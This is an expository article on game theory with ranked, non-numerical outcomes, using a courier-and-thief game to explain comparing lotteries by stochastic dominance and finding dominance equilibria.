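# Mixed strategies when outcomes are not numbers: comparing lotteries, and what extra assumptions it takes

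## Games that end in things and not in numbers

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which two or more parties, called players, act and the result depends on what all of them do. Its founding book is *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. A few years later, the mathematician John Nash added its best-known idea, the Nash equilibrium, which is a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Textbooks usually write the result of a game as one number per player, called a payoff, and assume that each player wants a large one.

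Many games end in things rather than numbers, such as a parcel delivered, a treaty signed or a candidate elected. The players can usually say which ending they would prefer, but often not by how much. A ranking is enough for much of game theory, because a player can use it to pick the best response as long as the other players do something definite. But players sometimes randomise to keep the other side guessing, as a goalkeeper or a tax inspector might. Each player then faces a lottery, such as a 30 per cent chance of one ending and a 70 per cent chance of another, and a ranking of the endings is not enough to rank the lotteries. In *Nash without Numbers*, Gemp, Lanctot and colleagues (2026) give the example of voters, who vote tactically without ever putting a number on an election result. Gemp and colleagues write that it is unclear how to extend the idea of a best response to cases where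 the other players randomise.

### Players, strategies, outcomes, preferences

A definition that keeps numbers out from the start comes from the computer scientist Stéphane Le Roux. An "abstract strategic game", as Le Roux (2007), in *Discrete Non Neterminism and Nash Equilibria for Strategy-Based Games*, defines it, has four ingredients:

- a set of players;
- for each player, a set of pure strategies, meaning definite choices of action with no randomising;
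- a rule that assigns an outcome to every profile, a profile being one strategy for each player;
- for each player, a preference relation, which records for any two outcomes whether the player prefers one to the other.

The outcome of a game can be anything. A game with payoffs is the special case in which each outcome is a list of numbers, one per player, and each player prefers lists with a bigger number in their own place. In a later paper, *From winning strategy to Nash equilibrium*, Le Roux (2018) argues that there is no reason to let that special case stand for all games.

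Keeping outcomes and preferences apart also guards against the common mistake of assuming that players care only about their own winnings. The economist Giacomo Bonanno illustrates this with the British television show *Golden Balls* (Bonanno (2015), in *Game Theory*). Two contestants, Sarah and Steven, each secretly pick "split" or "steal". If both split, each gets $50,000. If only one steals, that one gets $100,000 and the other gets nothing. If both steal, neither gets anything. If Sarah cares only about her own winnings, she should steal, since stealing never leaves her with less money. But the rules of the show don't specify what she cares about. Suppose she likes the even split best and, when she gets nothing herself, would rather see Steven paid than not. Then splitting is better for her whatever Steven does. With these preferences it is a different game, even though the rules and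 prizes are the same.

A player's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies if the player cannot get an outcome he or she prefers by changing only that strategy. A Nash equilibrium is a profile in which every player's strategy is a best reply to the others'. Le Roux describes every agent in such a profile as "happy".

Le Roux lets the preference relation be any relation, so a player may have no view about some pairs of outcomes. Bonanno requires the relation to be complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two outcomes, the player holds one to be at least as good as the other. Transitivity means that if the player holds A at least as good as B and B at least as good as C, then the player holds A at least as good as C. A preference relation with both properties is a ranking, which means one can list the outcomes from best to worst, with ties side by side. With a ranking,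 "nothing I could switch to is better" and "what I have is at least as good as anything I could switch to" are equivalent. Without completeness, the first can be true and the second false, because the player may have no view about how the current outcome compares with an alternative.

### The courier game

A courier has to get a parcel across a river and can take the bridge or the tunnel. A thief waits at one of the two. Neither sees the other's choice beforehand. The bridge is faster, and meeting the thief is worse in the tunnel.

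| | Thief waits on the bridge | Thief waits in the tunnel |
|---|---|---|
| **Courier takes the bridge** | R: robbed | E: early delivery |
| **Courier takes the tunnel** | L: late delivery | H: robbed and hurt |

The courier ranks the outcomes E, L, R, H from best to worst. The thief ranks them in exactly the reverse order: H, R, L, E. (He is not a pleasant thief.)

The game has no equilibrium in pure strategies, because in each of its four cells one player would rather switch. If both are on the bridge, the outcome is R. The courier prefers L to R, so she switches to the tunnel, and the parcel arrives late while the thief waits on the bridge. He prefers H to L, so he moves to the tunnel too. The courier prefers E to H, so she goes back to the bridge. The thief prefers R to E, so he follows her, which returns them to the first cell.

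The story closely resembles an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, where a fugitive must choose among three bridges while a pursuer waits at one of them. The pursuer can work out any good reason the fugitive has for choosing a particular bridge. *The Complexity of Computing Robust Mediated Equilibria in Ordinal Games* (Conitzer, 2024) presents the courier game with unnamed outcomes, as a variant of matching pennies. In matching pennies, the standard example of a game without a pure equilibrium, two players each show one side of a coin, and one wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. In the courier game, the players also care how they win or lose. The courier prefers an early delivery to a late one, and a robbery on the bridge to a beating in the tunnel.

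The walk round the table used only the courier's preferences between L and R and between E and H, and the thief's between H and L and between R and E. It didn't use the courier's preference for early delivery over late, because she cannot turn one into the other by changing her own route. So finding pure equilibria doesn't require the whole ranking, let alone numbers. Anyone who finds numbers handier can write 4, 3, 2, 1 for the courier's E, L, R, H, or 1,000, 3, 2.9 and −50. Every comparison comes out the same way, so both sets of labels give the same pure equilibria.

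### How often this happens

Games with no pure equilibrium might be rare enough to ignore. One can check this by counting them among games with two players, two strategies each, and no ties.

Each player has a best reply to each of the other's two choices, so there are four possible reply patterns for the courier and four for the thief, which makes sixteen combinations. If the courier has the same best reply to both of the thief's choices, she plays it, the thief plays his best reply to that, and the result is an equilibrium. The same holds if the thief has one best reply to both of her choices. In the remaining four combinations, each player's best reply depends on what the other does, so each wants either to meet the other or to avoid the other. If both want to meet, or both want to avoid each other, there are two equilibria. If one wants to meet and the other to avoid, no pair of choices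 is an equilibrium, because one player always wants to switch. Either player could be the one who wants to meet, so this happens in two of the sixteen combinations, or one in eight.

*Classification of Two-Person Ordinal Bimatrix Games*, by Bárány, Lee and Shubik, gives another way to check the one-in-eight figure. With four outcomes and no ties, two players can have 24 × 24 = 576 pairs of rankings. The resulting games fall into 78 classes if games that differ only in the order of the rows, the order of the columns or the names of the players count as the same. Nine of these classes have no pure equilibrium, and the courier game belongs to one of them. Each of the nine contains eight games, so 72 of the 576 games, or one in eight, have no pure equilibrium.

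The figure is also a probability if one draws every payoff independently from the same continuous distribution. All best-reply patterns are then equally likely, as Heinrich, Jang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Best-response dynamics, playing sequences, and convergence to equilibrium in random games*. A pure equilibrium is less likely to exist in bigger games. With two players and m strategies each, a given cell is a best reply for each player with chance 1/m, so it is an equilibrium with chance 1/m². There are m² cells, so the expected number of pure equilibria is exactly one, whatever the size of the game. As m grows, the number of equilibria behaves more and more like a count of rare independent events, and the chance of finding none approaches 1/e, about 37 per cent.

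Real games are not drawn at random. Bárány and colleagues warn that games with a special structure can be a vanishing share of all games and still matter a great deal in practice. Their example is games of pure opposition, in which one player's ranking is the reverse of the other's. The courier game is one of these. There are 24 such games with two strategies for each player, one for every way of placing four ranked outcomes in four cells. A pure equilibrium is missing exactly when one player's two favourite outcomes sit on the same diagonal, as the courier's E and L do. This happens in eight of the 24 games, or one in three.

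### Randomising, and what it produces

If the courier always takes the bridge, the thief will learn to wait there. Always taking the tunnel is even worse for her. She can be less predictable by using a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over a player's pure strategies, for example taking the bridge with probability 0.6 and the tunnel with probability 0.4. A pure strategy is the extreme case that puts probability 1 on a single action. *Pure Nash Equilibria and Best-Response Dynamics in Random Games* (Amiet, Collevecchio and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard result for games with numerical payoffs: finite games always have mixed equilibria, although they may have no pure ones. But Nash's proof compares strategies by their average payoffs, and the courier game has no numerical payoffs to average.

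To see what it has instead, let p be the probability that the courier takes the bridge and q the probability that the thief waits there. They choose separately, so the probabilities multiply. Both are on the bridge with probability pq, which gives R. The courier is on the bridge and the thief in the tunnel with probability p(1 − q), which gives E. The other two cells work the same way, and together they make

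pq · R + p(1 − q) · E + (1 − p)q · L + (1 − p)(1 − q) · H.

The four weights add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution over outcomes, which is called a lottery. The lottery that a pair of mixed strategies produces is their expected outcome. If p and q are both 1, the expected outcome is R for certain. If p is 1/2 and q is 3/4, it is a 3/8 chance of R, a 1/8 chance of E, a 3/8 chance of L and a 1/8 chance of H.

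That formula lists the chance of each outcome. Its plus signs do not stand for addition, since three-eighths of a robbery and an eighth of an early delivery have no sum. Bonanno sets a trick exercise in which the reader must find the expected value of a lottery over a dinner at the White House, a free puppy and $600. The lottery has no expected value, because the prizes are not numbers. Le Roux meets the same problem when he tries to give his abstract games mixed strategies. He notes that the expected outcomes are "not outcomes a priori", so there is no obvious way to compare them.

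The courier must be able to compare lotteries if "best reply" is to mean anything for her. Suppose she knows that the thief waits on the bridge three days in four. Taking the bridge gives her a 3/4 chance of R and a 1/4 chance of E. Taking the tunnel gives her a 3/4 chance of L and a 1/4 chance of H. The bridge gives her a chance of the best outcome with no risk of the worst, while the tunnel makes delivery much more likely but carries some risk of a beating. Her ranking puts E, L, R and H in order, but it doesn't include either lottery.

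The ranking alone does not determine which route has the higher average, because any numbers in the same order represent it equally well. With the labels 4, 3, 2, 1, the bridge averages 3/4 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 = 2.5 and the tunnel averages 3/4 × 3 + 1/4 × 1 = 2.5, so they tie. If early delivery is labelled 10 instead of 4, the ranking stays the same, but the bridge is ahead by 4 to 2.5. If it is labelled 3.1, the tunnel is ahead by 2.5 to 2.275.

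Ordinal numbers carry only an order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy relabels three options from 3, 2, 1 to 7,326, 12.6 and −1,000,000 and counts the two lists as the same function. With cardinal numbers the sizes of the gaps matter too, and a cardinal utility function is one whose averages rank lotteries as the player does. In Conitzer's example, a student prefers an A to a B and a B to a C, and can do a safe project that is sure to earn a B or a risky one that earns an A or a C. If the risky project gives an even chance of each, a student who needs a B to stay in the programme might have utilities of 1, 0.99 and 0 for the three grades, and should play safe. Another student with the same ranking, who is applying somewhere that accepts only straight As, might have utilities of 1, 0.01 and 0, and should gamble.

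A small change in payoffs can eliminate an equilibrium of a game even when the order of the payoffs stays the same. Conitzer gives two such three-by-three games, whose payoffs differ by 0.1 in a few cells. The first has an equilibrium in which one player chooses the top row and the other mixes equally between the first two columns. Against that mix, the top row averages 8.5 and each of the other rows averages 8.45. In the second game, the other rows each average 8.55, so this equilibrium disappears. The pure equilibrium in the bottom right-hand corner exists in both games.

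One could also ask the courier to rank the lotteries, treating each as an outcome. *α-Rank-Collections* (2022) objects that a few outcomes give rise to a great many lotteries, each of which adds to the work of measurement. Four outcomes yield infinitely many lotteries, so no questionnaire can cover them all. Any usable method therefore needs a principle for inferring the rest from a limited number of answers. The least controversial principle is that shifting probability from a worse outcome to a better one improves a lottery. It leads to a comparison called stochastic dominance, which requires only the courier's existing ranking of the outcomes.

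## Comparing lotteries when only a ranking is known

Before using stochastic dominance, one might try the simpler approach of averaging either the outcomes themselves or their places in the ranking.

### Averaging outcomes, averaging ranks

Outcomes that are amounts of something have averages. An even chance of £40 or nothing averages £20, which a player can compare with any other sum of money. Aziz (2016), in *Participation Incentives in Randomized Social Choice*, mentions a case without money, in which listeners vote on how much airtime a radio channel gives to each genre. A weighted sum of genres is then a schedule. Two delivery addresses also have a midpoint, though it may not be somewhere a delivery can be made.

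Even when the outcomes are sums of money, preferring the lottery with the higher average is an extra assumption about risk. Anyone who follows that rule must prefer an even chance of £2.1 million or nothing to a certain £1 million, but many people who like money would take the million. The rule treats every extra pound as worth the same as the last. Preferring more money to less doesn't imply this, because it only ranks sums of money.

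Ranks can be averaged even when the outcomes themselves can't, but the comparison then depends on which numbers stand for the ranks. In the example of the courier's two routes, changing the numbers while keeping their order could change which route was ahead. The same problem arises when one of the options is certain. If three outcomes are scored 3, 2 and 1, getting the middle outcome for certain ties with an even chance of the best and the worst, because both average 2. If they are scored 10, 2 and 1, the certain outcome still scores 2, but the even chance averages 5.5.

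Scoring the outcomes 3, 2, 1 adds an assumption to the ranking, just as scoring them 10, 2, 1 does, even though it looks more neutral. It treats the step from worst to middle as equal to the step from middle to best. Universities make the same assumption about grades when they compute a grade point average.

Conitzer's two students, who each choose between a safe project and a risky one, show how much depends on those steps. If an A has a utility of 1 and a C has a utility of 0, a risky project that earns an A with probability r and otherwise a C has an average utility of r. The safe project earns a B, so a student should gamble exactly when r is higher than the utility of a B. The threshold is 99 per cent for the student who needs a B and 1 per cent for the one who needs straight As. Conitzer adds a third student, who is in both situations at once and might value a B at 0.5. If the risky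 project has an even chance of success, this student has no reason to prefer either project.

### Stochastic dominance

The three students agree on some choices. If one risky project has a 60 per cent chance of an A and another has a 50 per cent chance, and failure means a C in both, all three prefer the first. In choices of this kind, one lottery stochastically dominates the other. This means that, for every outcome, the dominant lottery gives at least as high a chance of doing at least that well, and for some outcome it gives a higher chance.

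The courier can apply this to her two routes, first when the thief tosses a coin to decide where to wait, and then when he waits on the bridge three days in four. The chance of H or better is always 1, which leaves three rows to check.

| Chance of | Bridge (thief there 1/2) | Tunnel (thief on bridge 1/2) | Bridge (thief there 3/4) | Tunnel (thief on bridge 3/4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
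| L or better | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| R or better | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 |

Against the coin toss, the bridge is at least as good as the tunnel in every row and better in two, so it dominates the tunnel. Against the thief who favours the bridge, the bridge is better in the first and last rows but worse in the middle one. Neither route dominates the other, so the two lotteries are incomparable.

Incomparable lotteries are not tied. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) illustrates this with three lotteries over abstract prizes, replaced here by grades. Project 1 gives chances of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for an A, a B and a C. Project 2 gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and project 3 gives 0.7, 0 and 0.3. Project 2 dominates project 1, while project 3 is incomparable with both. If "incomparable" meant "equally good", projects 1 and 2 would both be as good as project 3, and therefore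 as good as each other, which contradicts the dominance of project 2 over project 1.

Dominance leaves many pairs of lotteries unranked. For example, a project that is certain to get a B is incomparable with any project that has some chance of an A and some chance of a C, even if the chance of an A is 99 per cent.

The philosopher Russell, in *Fixing Stochastic Dominance*, traces stochastic dominance to two weak assumptions. An option is at least as good as another if it is certain to turn out at least as well, and two options are equally good if they give every outcome the same probability. In Russell's example, gamble A wins a scooter if a drawn card is red, and gamble B wins it only if the card is a club. A isn't certain to turn out at least as well as B, since the card might be a club. But B is as good as a gamble that wins on a diamond, and A is certain to do at least as well as that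 gamble, so A is at least as good as B.

The courier relies on the second principle when she takes the bridge against a coin-tossing thief. On days when he waits on the bridge, she would have done better in the tunnel. The bridge dominates only because she can compare E with L and R with H, each with a half chance, even though the outcomes in each pair result from different choices by the thief. Russell reports that most decision theorists accept the principle, but that some reject it when the outcomes are incomparable.

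### Why it is the same as agreement among utility functions

A utility function is consistent with a ranking if it gives higher numbers to outcomes ranked higher. Every ranking has infinitely many consistent utility functions, and one lottery dominates another exactly when its average utility is higher under all of them.

The proof is short when there are finitely many outcomes and no ties. List the outcomes from best to worst, with utilities u₁ > u₂ > … > uₙ. Let Pₖ be the chance that lottery p yields one of the best k outcomes, and Qₖ the same chance for lottery q. Now picture the utilities as a staircase with the worst outcome at the bottom. The step between outcome k + 1 and outcome k has height uₖ − uₖ₊₁, and a player has climbed it exactly when the result is one of the best k, which under p has probability Pₖ. So the average utility of p is

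uₙ + (u₁ − u₂)P₁ + (u₂ − u₃)P₂ + … + (uₙ₋₁ − uₙ)Pₙ₋₁.

Subtracting the same expression for q gives the difference between them:

(u₁ − u₂)(P₁ − Q₁) + (u₂ − u₃)(P₂ − Q₂) + … + (uₙ₋₁ − uₙ)(Pₙ₋₁ − Qₙ₋₁).

Every step has positive height. If p dominates q, none of the terms is negative and at least one is positive, so p has the higher average whatever the heights are. If p does not dominate q, either every Pₖ equals Qₖ, so the lotteries are identical and tie, or some Pₖ is smaller than Qₖ. In the second case, if step k is one unit high and all the others are small enough, term k outweighs the rest and q has the higher average. Conitzer proves the second case with a simpler function, worth 1 for outcome k and everything better and 0 for everything else. This function can give outcomes of different rank equal utility, which Conitzer allows.

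So a question about infinitely many utility functions comes down to n − 1 comparisons, which for the courier means three. The formula also isolates the missing information when dominance fails. With the thief on the bridge three days in four, the bridge's average minus the tunnel's is

¼(E − L) − ½(L − R) + ¼(R − H),

where the letters now stand for utilities. The bridge is better if the gap between early and late delivery, plus the gap between a robbery and a beating, comes to more than twice the gap between late delivery and robbery. Someone who knows only the courier's ranking knows that all three gaps are positive, and nothing else about them.

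Heo, Manjunath and Alva (2024), in *Unambiguous Efficiency of Random Allocations*, point out that two lotteries are incomparable exactly when two utility functions consistent with the ranking order them differently. They show that a planner who knows only the rankings can therefore miss an improvement. Suppose three people each get one of three objects by lottery, and all prefer a to b and b to c. The first has an even chance of a or c. The other two each have a 1/4 chance of a, a 1/2 chance of b and a 1/4 chance of c. All three value a at 1 and c at 0, but the first values b at 0.9 and the others value it at 0.1. If the first instead gets b for certain and the others each get an even chance of a or c, the first person's average utility rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and everyone else's from 0.3 to 0.5. The planner can't tell that everyone gains, because each person's old and new lotteries are incomparable.

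### Rankings with gaps

The definition needs to be changed for players who have no view about how certain pairs of outcomes compare. In Russell's example, a writer called Inga wants good coffee and a quiet room. Having both is best and having neither is worst, but she doesn't prefer coffee alone to quiet alone, or the reverse, and she doesn't consider them equally good. One café gives her both with probability 2/3 and is otherwise shut, so she gets neither. The other gives her both, coffee alone or quiet alone, each with probability 1/3.

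The first café can have a lower average value than the second even though it does at least as well when we check outcome by outcome. It has the higher chance of both coffee and quiet (2/3 against 1/3), and the cafés are level on "at least coffee" (2/3 each), "at least quiet" (2/3 each) and "at least neither" (1 each). But if Inga values both at 1, either one alone at 0.9 and neither at 0, the first café averages about 0.67 and the second about 0.93.

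The check missed the chance of getting at least one of the two things, which is 2/3 at the first café and 1 at the second. No single outcome marks that threshold, so Russell uses sets of outcomes as thresholds instead. A set is upward-closed if, whenever it contains an outcome, it also contains every outcome at least as good. One lottery dominates another if it gives every upward-closed set at least as high a chance and gives at least one such set a higher chance. The cafés are then incomparable, because the first gives a higher chance of getting both things and the second gives a higher chance of getting at least one. When the ranking is complete and there are finitely many outcomes, the upward-closed sets are just the sets of the best k outcomes, so this definition reduces to the old one.

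The staircase proof carries over. For any consistent utility function, the outcomes above a given height form an upward-closed set, so the average utility is again a sum of steps, each multiplied by the chance of such a set. If p gives every upward-closed set at least as high a chance as q does, its average is at least as high. It is strictly higher if p also gives some upward-closed set U a higher chance. Lowering the utility of everything in U by an amount too small to put any ranked pair out of order still leaves p's average no lower than q's, and undoing the change raises p's average by more than q's. Conversely, if q gives some upward-closed set a higher chance than p does, q has the higher average under a utility function that assigns roughly 1 to everything in that set and roughly 0 to everything else, with tiny differences to keep ranked pairs in order.

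There can be up to 2ⁿ upward-closed sets of n outcomes, which happens when a player ranks none of the outcomes against any other. Conitzer shows that a computer can still run the test quickly by turning it into a standard problem of finding the largest flow through a network.

### Two outcomes

None of these difficulties arises when there are only two outcomes, one better than the other. Each lottery is then determined by its probability of giving the better outcome, and a lottery with a higher probability dominates one with a lower probability. The sum in the proof has only one term, so the height of the step can't change its sign.

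Dominance can also compare lotteries over the same two outcomes. If the thief is sure to be on the bridge, the courier's choices produce only R and L, and she does better the more often she takes the tunnel. Le Roux regards giving more weight to the preferred outcome as the natural way to extend a preference. The same reasoning applies to games in which the players care only about winning. Suppose the courier and the thief care only about whether the parcel arrives. Early and late delivery then count as one outcome, the robbery and the beating count as another, and the game becomes matching pennies. Against a thief who waits on the bridge three days in four, the parcel arrives with probability 3/4 by the tunnel and 1/4 by the bridge. The tunnel therefore dominates, although the two routes were incomparable when the courier distinguished four outcomes.

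The problem returns with a third level, because the middle outcome must then be compared with a gamble on the best and the worst.

### Is every further step artificial?

Le Roux argues that for mixtures of more than two outcomes, going further would require an "artificial choice". The argument uses a game with the same pattern of preferences as the courier game, so the courier and the thief can illustrate it. The courier tosses a coin to choose between her routes. If the thief also tosses a coin, the chances of R, E, L and H are each 1/4. If he waits on the bridge only one day in three, they are 1/6, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/3, respectively.

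The thief prefers R to E and H to L. He likes the first lottery's division of probability between R and E better, but the second lottery's division between H and L better. These two preferences give no reason to put one consideration above the other, so Le Roux concludes that it is reasonable to say the thief prefers neither lottery.

The rest of a ranking can sometimes settle which lottery is better. A thief who ranked the outcomes H, R, E, L would still prefer R to E and H to L, but for him the second lottery would dominate the first. The actual thief's ranking of H, R, L, E doesn't settle the comparison, because the second lottery gives him a better chance of H, the same chance of R or better, and a worse chance of L or better. The second lottery has the higher average only if the gap between H and R is bigger, for him, than the gap between L and E.

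So a ranking does not single out one way of ordering all the lotteries, but there are several candidates. Any utility function consistent with the ranking supplies one, and the expected utility theorem gives conditions under which a player must have such a function. Other orderings need only the ranking. Aziz describes a rule under which a player compares the chances of the best outcome first, then of the second best if those are equal, and so on. This rule agrees with dominance wherever dominance applies, and it compares every pair of lotteries. A thief who followed it would choose the second lottery, for its higher chance of H. The reverse rule, which starts by avoiding the worst outcome, has the same properties, but a thief who followed it would choose the first. Both rules are extreme. Under the best-first rule, for example, the thief would give up a certain robbery for a one-in-a-thousand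 chance of H, with an early delivery the rest of the time.

A less extreme method adds one number to the ranking. In *Quantile agent utility and implications to randomized social choice*, Caragiannis, Frank and Roy (2025) give each player a number h, at least 0 and below 1, that reflects the player's attitude to risk. The player goes through each lottery's outcomes from the worst upwards, adding their chances until the total exceeds h, and then compares the lotteries by the outcomes reached. When the thief waits on the bridge three days in four, a courier with h below 1/4 compares R with H and takes the bridge. If h is at least 1/4 but below 3/4, she compares L with R and takes the tunnel. If h is 3/4 or more, she compares E with L and takes the bridge again.

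Relabelling the outcomes with other numbers in the same order never changes these comparisons, but it can reverse a comparison of averages, as *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?* (2025) notes. Caragiannis and colleagues prove a counterpart of the utility theorem: one lottery is at least as good as another by the dominance test exactly when its representative is at least as good as the other's for every h. But the method is coarse. With h at 1/2, the courier is indifferent between a certain late delivery and a lottery that gives a 51 per cent chance of a late delivery and a 49 per cent chance of a beating, although the first dominates the second.

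Another option is to prefer the lottery less likely to bring regret, which *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (2022) adopts for voters. If the courier imagines drawing one result from each route independently, the tunnel's result is better 9 times in 16, so she takes the tunnel. But this rule can lead someone to prefer a first lottery to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first.

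An analyst who picked one of these rules for the courier would be making the artificial choice that Le Roux objects to. The objection is much weaker if the courier has her own preference between the two routes and someone asks her what it is.

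## Looking for equilibria with the ranking alone

Conitzer notes that in a mixed Nash equilibrium with utilities, each player's probabilities generally leave the other player exactly indifferent between several options. If we know only how the courier ranks the outcomes, and haven't asked which route she prefers, we can't tell when she is indifferent, because the ranking doesn't determine her average utilities. But we can require only that no player has a clearly better strategy to switch to.

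In a dominance equilibrium, no player can switch to another mixed strategy whose lottery stochastically dominates their current one. The decision theorist Peter Fishburn studied games in which players compare lotteries this way in *Non-cooperative stochastic dominance games* (1978). Every pure equilibrium is also a dominance equilibrium, since a player who can't reach a better outcome can't reach a dominating lottery. But a player in a dominance equilibrium may have no view about how the current lottery compares with the alternatives.

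### Solving the courier game

As before, p is the probability that the courier takes the bridge, and q is the probability that the thief waits there. The two routes compare as follows for the courier.

| Chance of | Bridge | Tunnel | Bridge minus tunnel |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1 − q | 0 | 1 − q |
| L or better | 1 − q | q | 1 − 2q |
| R or better | 1 | q | 1 − q |

The same table also covers mixed strategies. If the courier raises p by some amount, each of the three chances changes by that amount times the entry in the last column. So if the bridge dominates the tunnel, a mix with a higher probability of taking the bridge always dominates one with a lower probability. If neither route dominates the other, no mix of the two dominates any other mix.

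When q is at most 1/2, no entry in the last column is negative and at least two are positive, so the courier must take the bridge for certain. When q is 1, the entries are 0, −1 and 0, so she must take the tunnel for certain. When q is between 1/2 and 1, the first and last entries are positive and the middle one is negative, so every value of p is undominated.

The thief's table starts from his own favourite, H.

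| Chance of | Waiting on the bridge | Waiting in the tunnel | Bridge minus tunnel |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0 | 1 − p | −(1 − p) |
| R or better | p | 1 − p | 2p − 1 |
| L or better | 1 | 1 − p | p |

If p is strictly between 0 and 1, the last column's first entry is negative and its last entry is positive, so every value of q is undominated. If p is 1, he must wait on the bridge, and if p is 0, he must wait in the tunnel.

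The edges remain to be checked. If the courier always takes one route, the thief must always wait there, but then she must take the other. So p is strictly between 0 and 1 in any equilibrium. A p in that range is undominated for her only if q is strictly between 1/2 and 1, and every such q is undominated for him. The dominance equilibria are therefore exactly the pairs with 0 < p < 1 and 1/2 < q < 1, which fill half the square of all pairs (p, q), without the edges.

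If the courier and the thief cared only about whether the parcel arrives, just the middle row of each table would matter, and the only equilibrium would be p = 1/2 and q = 1/2. In the full courier game, they also distinguish early from late delivery, and a robbery from a beating. The equilibria then fill half a square, but this pair is not among them, because the bridge dominates the tunnel against a thief who tosses a coin.

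### Why the thief must favour the bridge

The bound of 1/2 on q comes from the order of the courier's outcomes. Her choice of route determines whether she gets E or H when the thief is in the tunnel, and L or R when he is on the bridge. Since L and R both lie between E and H in her ranking, the gap from E to H is bigger than the gap from L to R, whatever numbers she attaches to the outcomes. If the thief is equally likely to be in either place, she should therefore take the bridge, as she would if she knew he was in the tunnel. He can make her indifferent between the routes only by being on the bridge more than half the time.

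No such argument works for the thief. His choice determines whether the outcome is R or E when she is on the bridge, and whether it is H or L when she is in the tunnel. He ranks the outcomes H, R, L, E, so these two gaps overlap, and neither contains the other. Either gap could be larger, so his ranking puts no bound on p.

Le Roux gets a much less precise result from a game with the same cycle of preferences, in which each player compares only the outcomes they can switch between by changing strategy. For the courier, this would mean that she prefers E to H and L to R and has no other preferences. The bridge then raises her chance of E by 1 − q and lowers her chance of L by q. Because she has no view about how E compares with L, she can't weigh the gain against the loss unless q is 0 or 1. The thief is in the same position, so the equilibria are exactly the profiles in which both players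 use both strategies.

Le Roux calls it undesirable that almost all mixed profiles are equilibria, concludes that it matters only which strategies a player uses and not how probable each one is, and therefore replaces probability distributions with sets of strategies. But the conclusion depends on how few comparisons the players in the example make. In the courier game, a thief who waits on the bridge 60 per cent of the time can be part of an equilibrium and one who waits there 40 per cent of the time can't, even though both use both strategies and nobody has any utilities.

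*Preference graphs* (2025) studies games using the same limited information. The graph has a node for each profile. When two profiles differ only in one player's strategy, an arrow points to the one that player prefers. A node with no arrow leading out is a pure equilibrium. The courier game and matching pennies have the same graph, a ring of four arrows, so the graph doesn't show how the two games differ.

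A complete ranking doesn't always narrow the answer. Six rankings of the four outcomes, without ties, put E above H and L above R. One of the courier's gaps contains the other in only two of these rankings. In the remaining four, the gaps overlap or lie apart, as the thief's do, and the courier's ranking puts no bound on q. In games of pure opposition with two strategies each, no ties and no pure equilibrium, exactly one player's ranking supplies a bound. The best and worst outcomes lie in the same row or column, so one player has a choice between them, and both outcomes of that player's other choice fall inside the gap. Such games always have half a square of dominance equilibria.

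### Existence, and the link with utilities

Dominance equilibria exist in every finite game whose players have complete rankings. If we give each player any utility function consistent with their ranking, the resulting game has a mixed equilibrium by Nash's theorem. This is also a dominance equilibrium, because a mix that dominated a player's equilibrium mix would have a higher average utility under every consistent function, including the chosen one, and the player would gain by switching to it.

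Conversely, every dominance equilibrium is an ordinary Nash equilibrium for some choice of consistent utility functions. When the other players' strategies are fixed, each mix open to a player has a list of probabilities, giving the chance of the best outcome, of one of the best two, and so on. These lists fill a flat-sided solid because they are the weighted averages of the lists for the player's finitely many pure strategies. A mix is undominated if no other list in the solid is at least as high in every entry and higher in one. By a standard result about such solids, the list for an undominated mix maximizes some weighted sum of the entries with all weights positive. A utility function that rises by these weights from each outcome to the next better one is consistent, and it makes the mix a best reply.

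So the half square is the set of all mixed equilibria the courier and the thief could have, depending on how we fill in the missing numbers. If both label their outcomes 4, 3, 2, 1 from best to worst, the equilibrium is p = 1/2 and q = 3/4. Changing the courier's label for early delivery from 4 to 10 raises q to 0.9, and changing it from 4 to 3.1 lowers q to about 0.68.

In a Nash equilibrium with known utilities, any mix of best replies is itself a best reply. This property fails under dominance, because a mix of undominated strategies can be dominated. Suppose a student can choose among three projects. The first is certain to earn a B. The second has a 60 per cent chance of an A and otherwise earns a C. The third has chances of 40, 50 and 10 per cent of an A, a B and a C. None of the three dominates another, but tossing a coin between the first two gives chances of 30, 50 and 20 per cent,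 which the third project dominates. Some utilities favour the first project and others favour the second, but no single set of utilities makes both of them best. In games with more than two strategies per player, we therefore have to test the mix itself as well as the strategies in it.

Perea, Peters and colleagues (2005), in *Stochastic dominance equilibria in two-person noncooperative games*, prove that each of a series of such equilibria exists and characterise them by utility functions. Each kind in the series makes a stricter assumption about the players' caution than the one before. Ordinary stochastic dominance is the first degree. To compare lotteries in the second degree, we list the outcomes from worst to best, find each lottery's chance of doing no better than each outcome, and keep a running total of these chances. One lottery dominates another if its running total is never higher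 and is somewhere lower. This is equivalent to agreement among the utility functions that are consistent with the ranking and whose steps get smaller towards the top. For the courier, second-degree dominance assumes that the gap between a beating and a robbery is bigger than the gap between a robbery and late delivery, which is bigger than the gap between late and early delivery. Each further degree repeats the summing and gives the bad outcomes more weight.

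Suppose the thief waits on the bridge 60 per cent of the time. Under first-degree dominance, the courier's two routes are incomparable. Under second-degree dominance, the bridge's running totals at H, R and L are 0, 0.6 and 1.2, all lower than the tunnel's 0.4, 0.8 and 1.8, so the bridge dominates. Working through the other cases leaves the pairs with 0 < p < 1/2 and 2/3 < q < 1, which is a sixth of the square instead of half. This reduction comes entirely from the assumption about gaps. *Generalized stochastic dominance and bad outcome aversion* (2010) isolates an assumption of this type as a property of preferences over lotteries, called "bad outcome aversion", and shows which sets of utility functions correspond to it.

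Perea and colleagues find that as the degree grows without limit, play converges to a form of maximin, the rule of making the worst case as good as possible. Surprisingly, each player ends up putting all weight on the strategy that maximises the opponent's worst outcome, among the strategies still in use as the degree grows. In the courier game, p goes to 0 and q goes to 1, so the parcel almost always arrives late.

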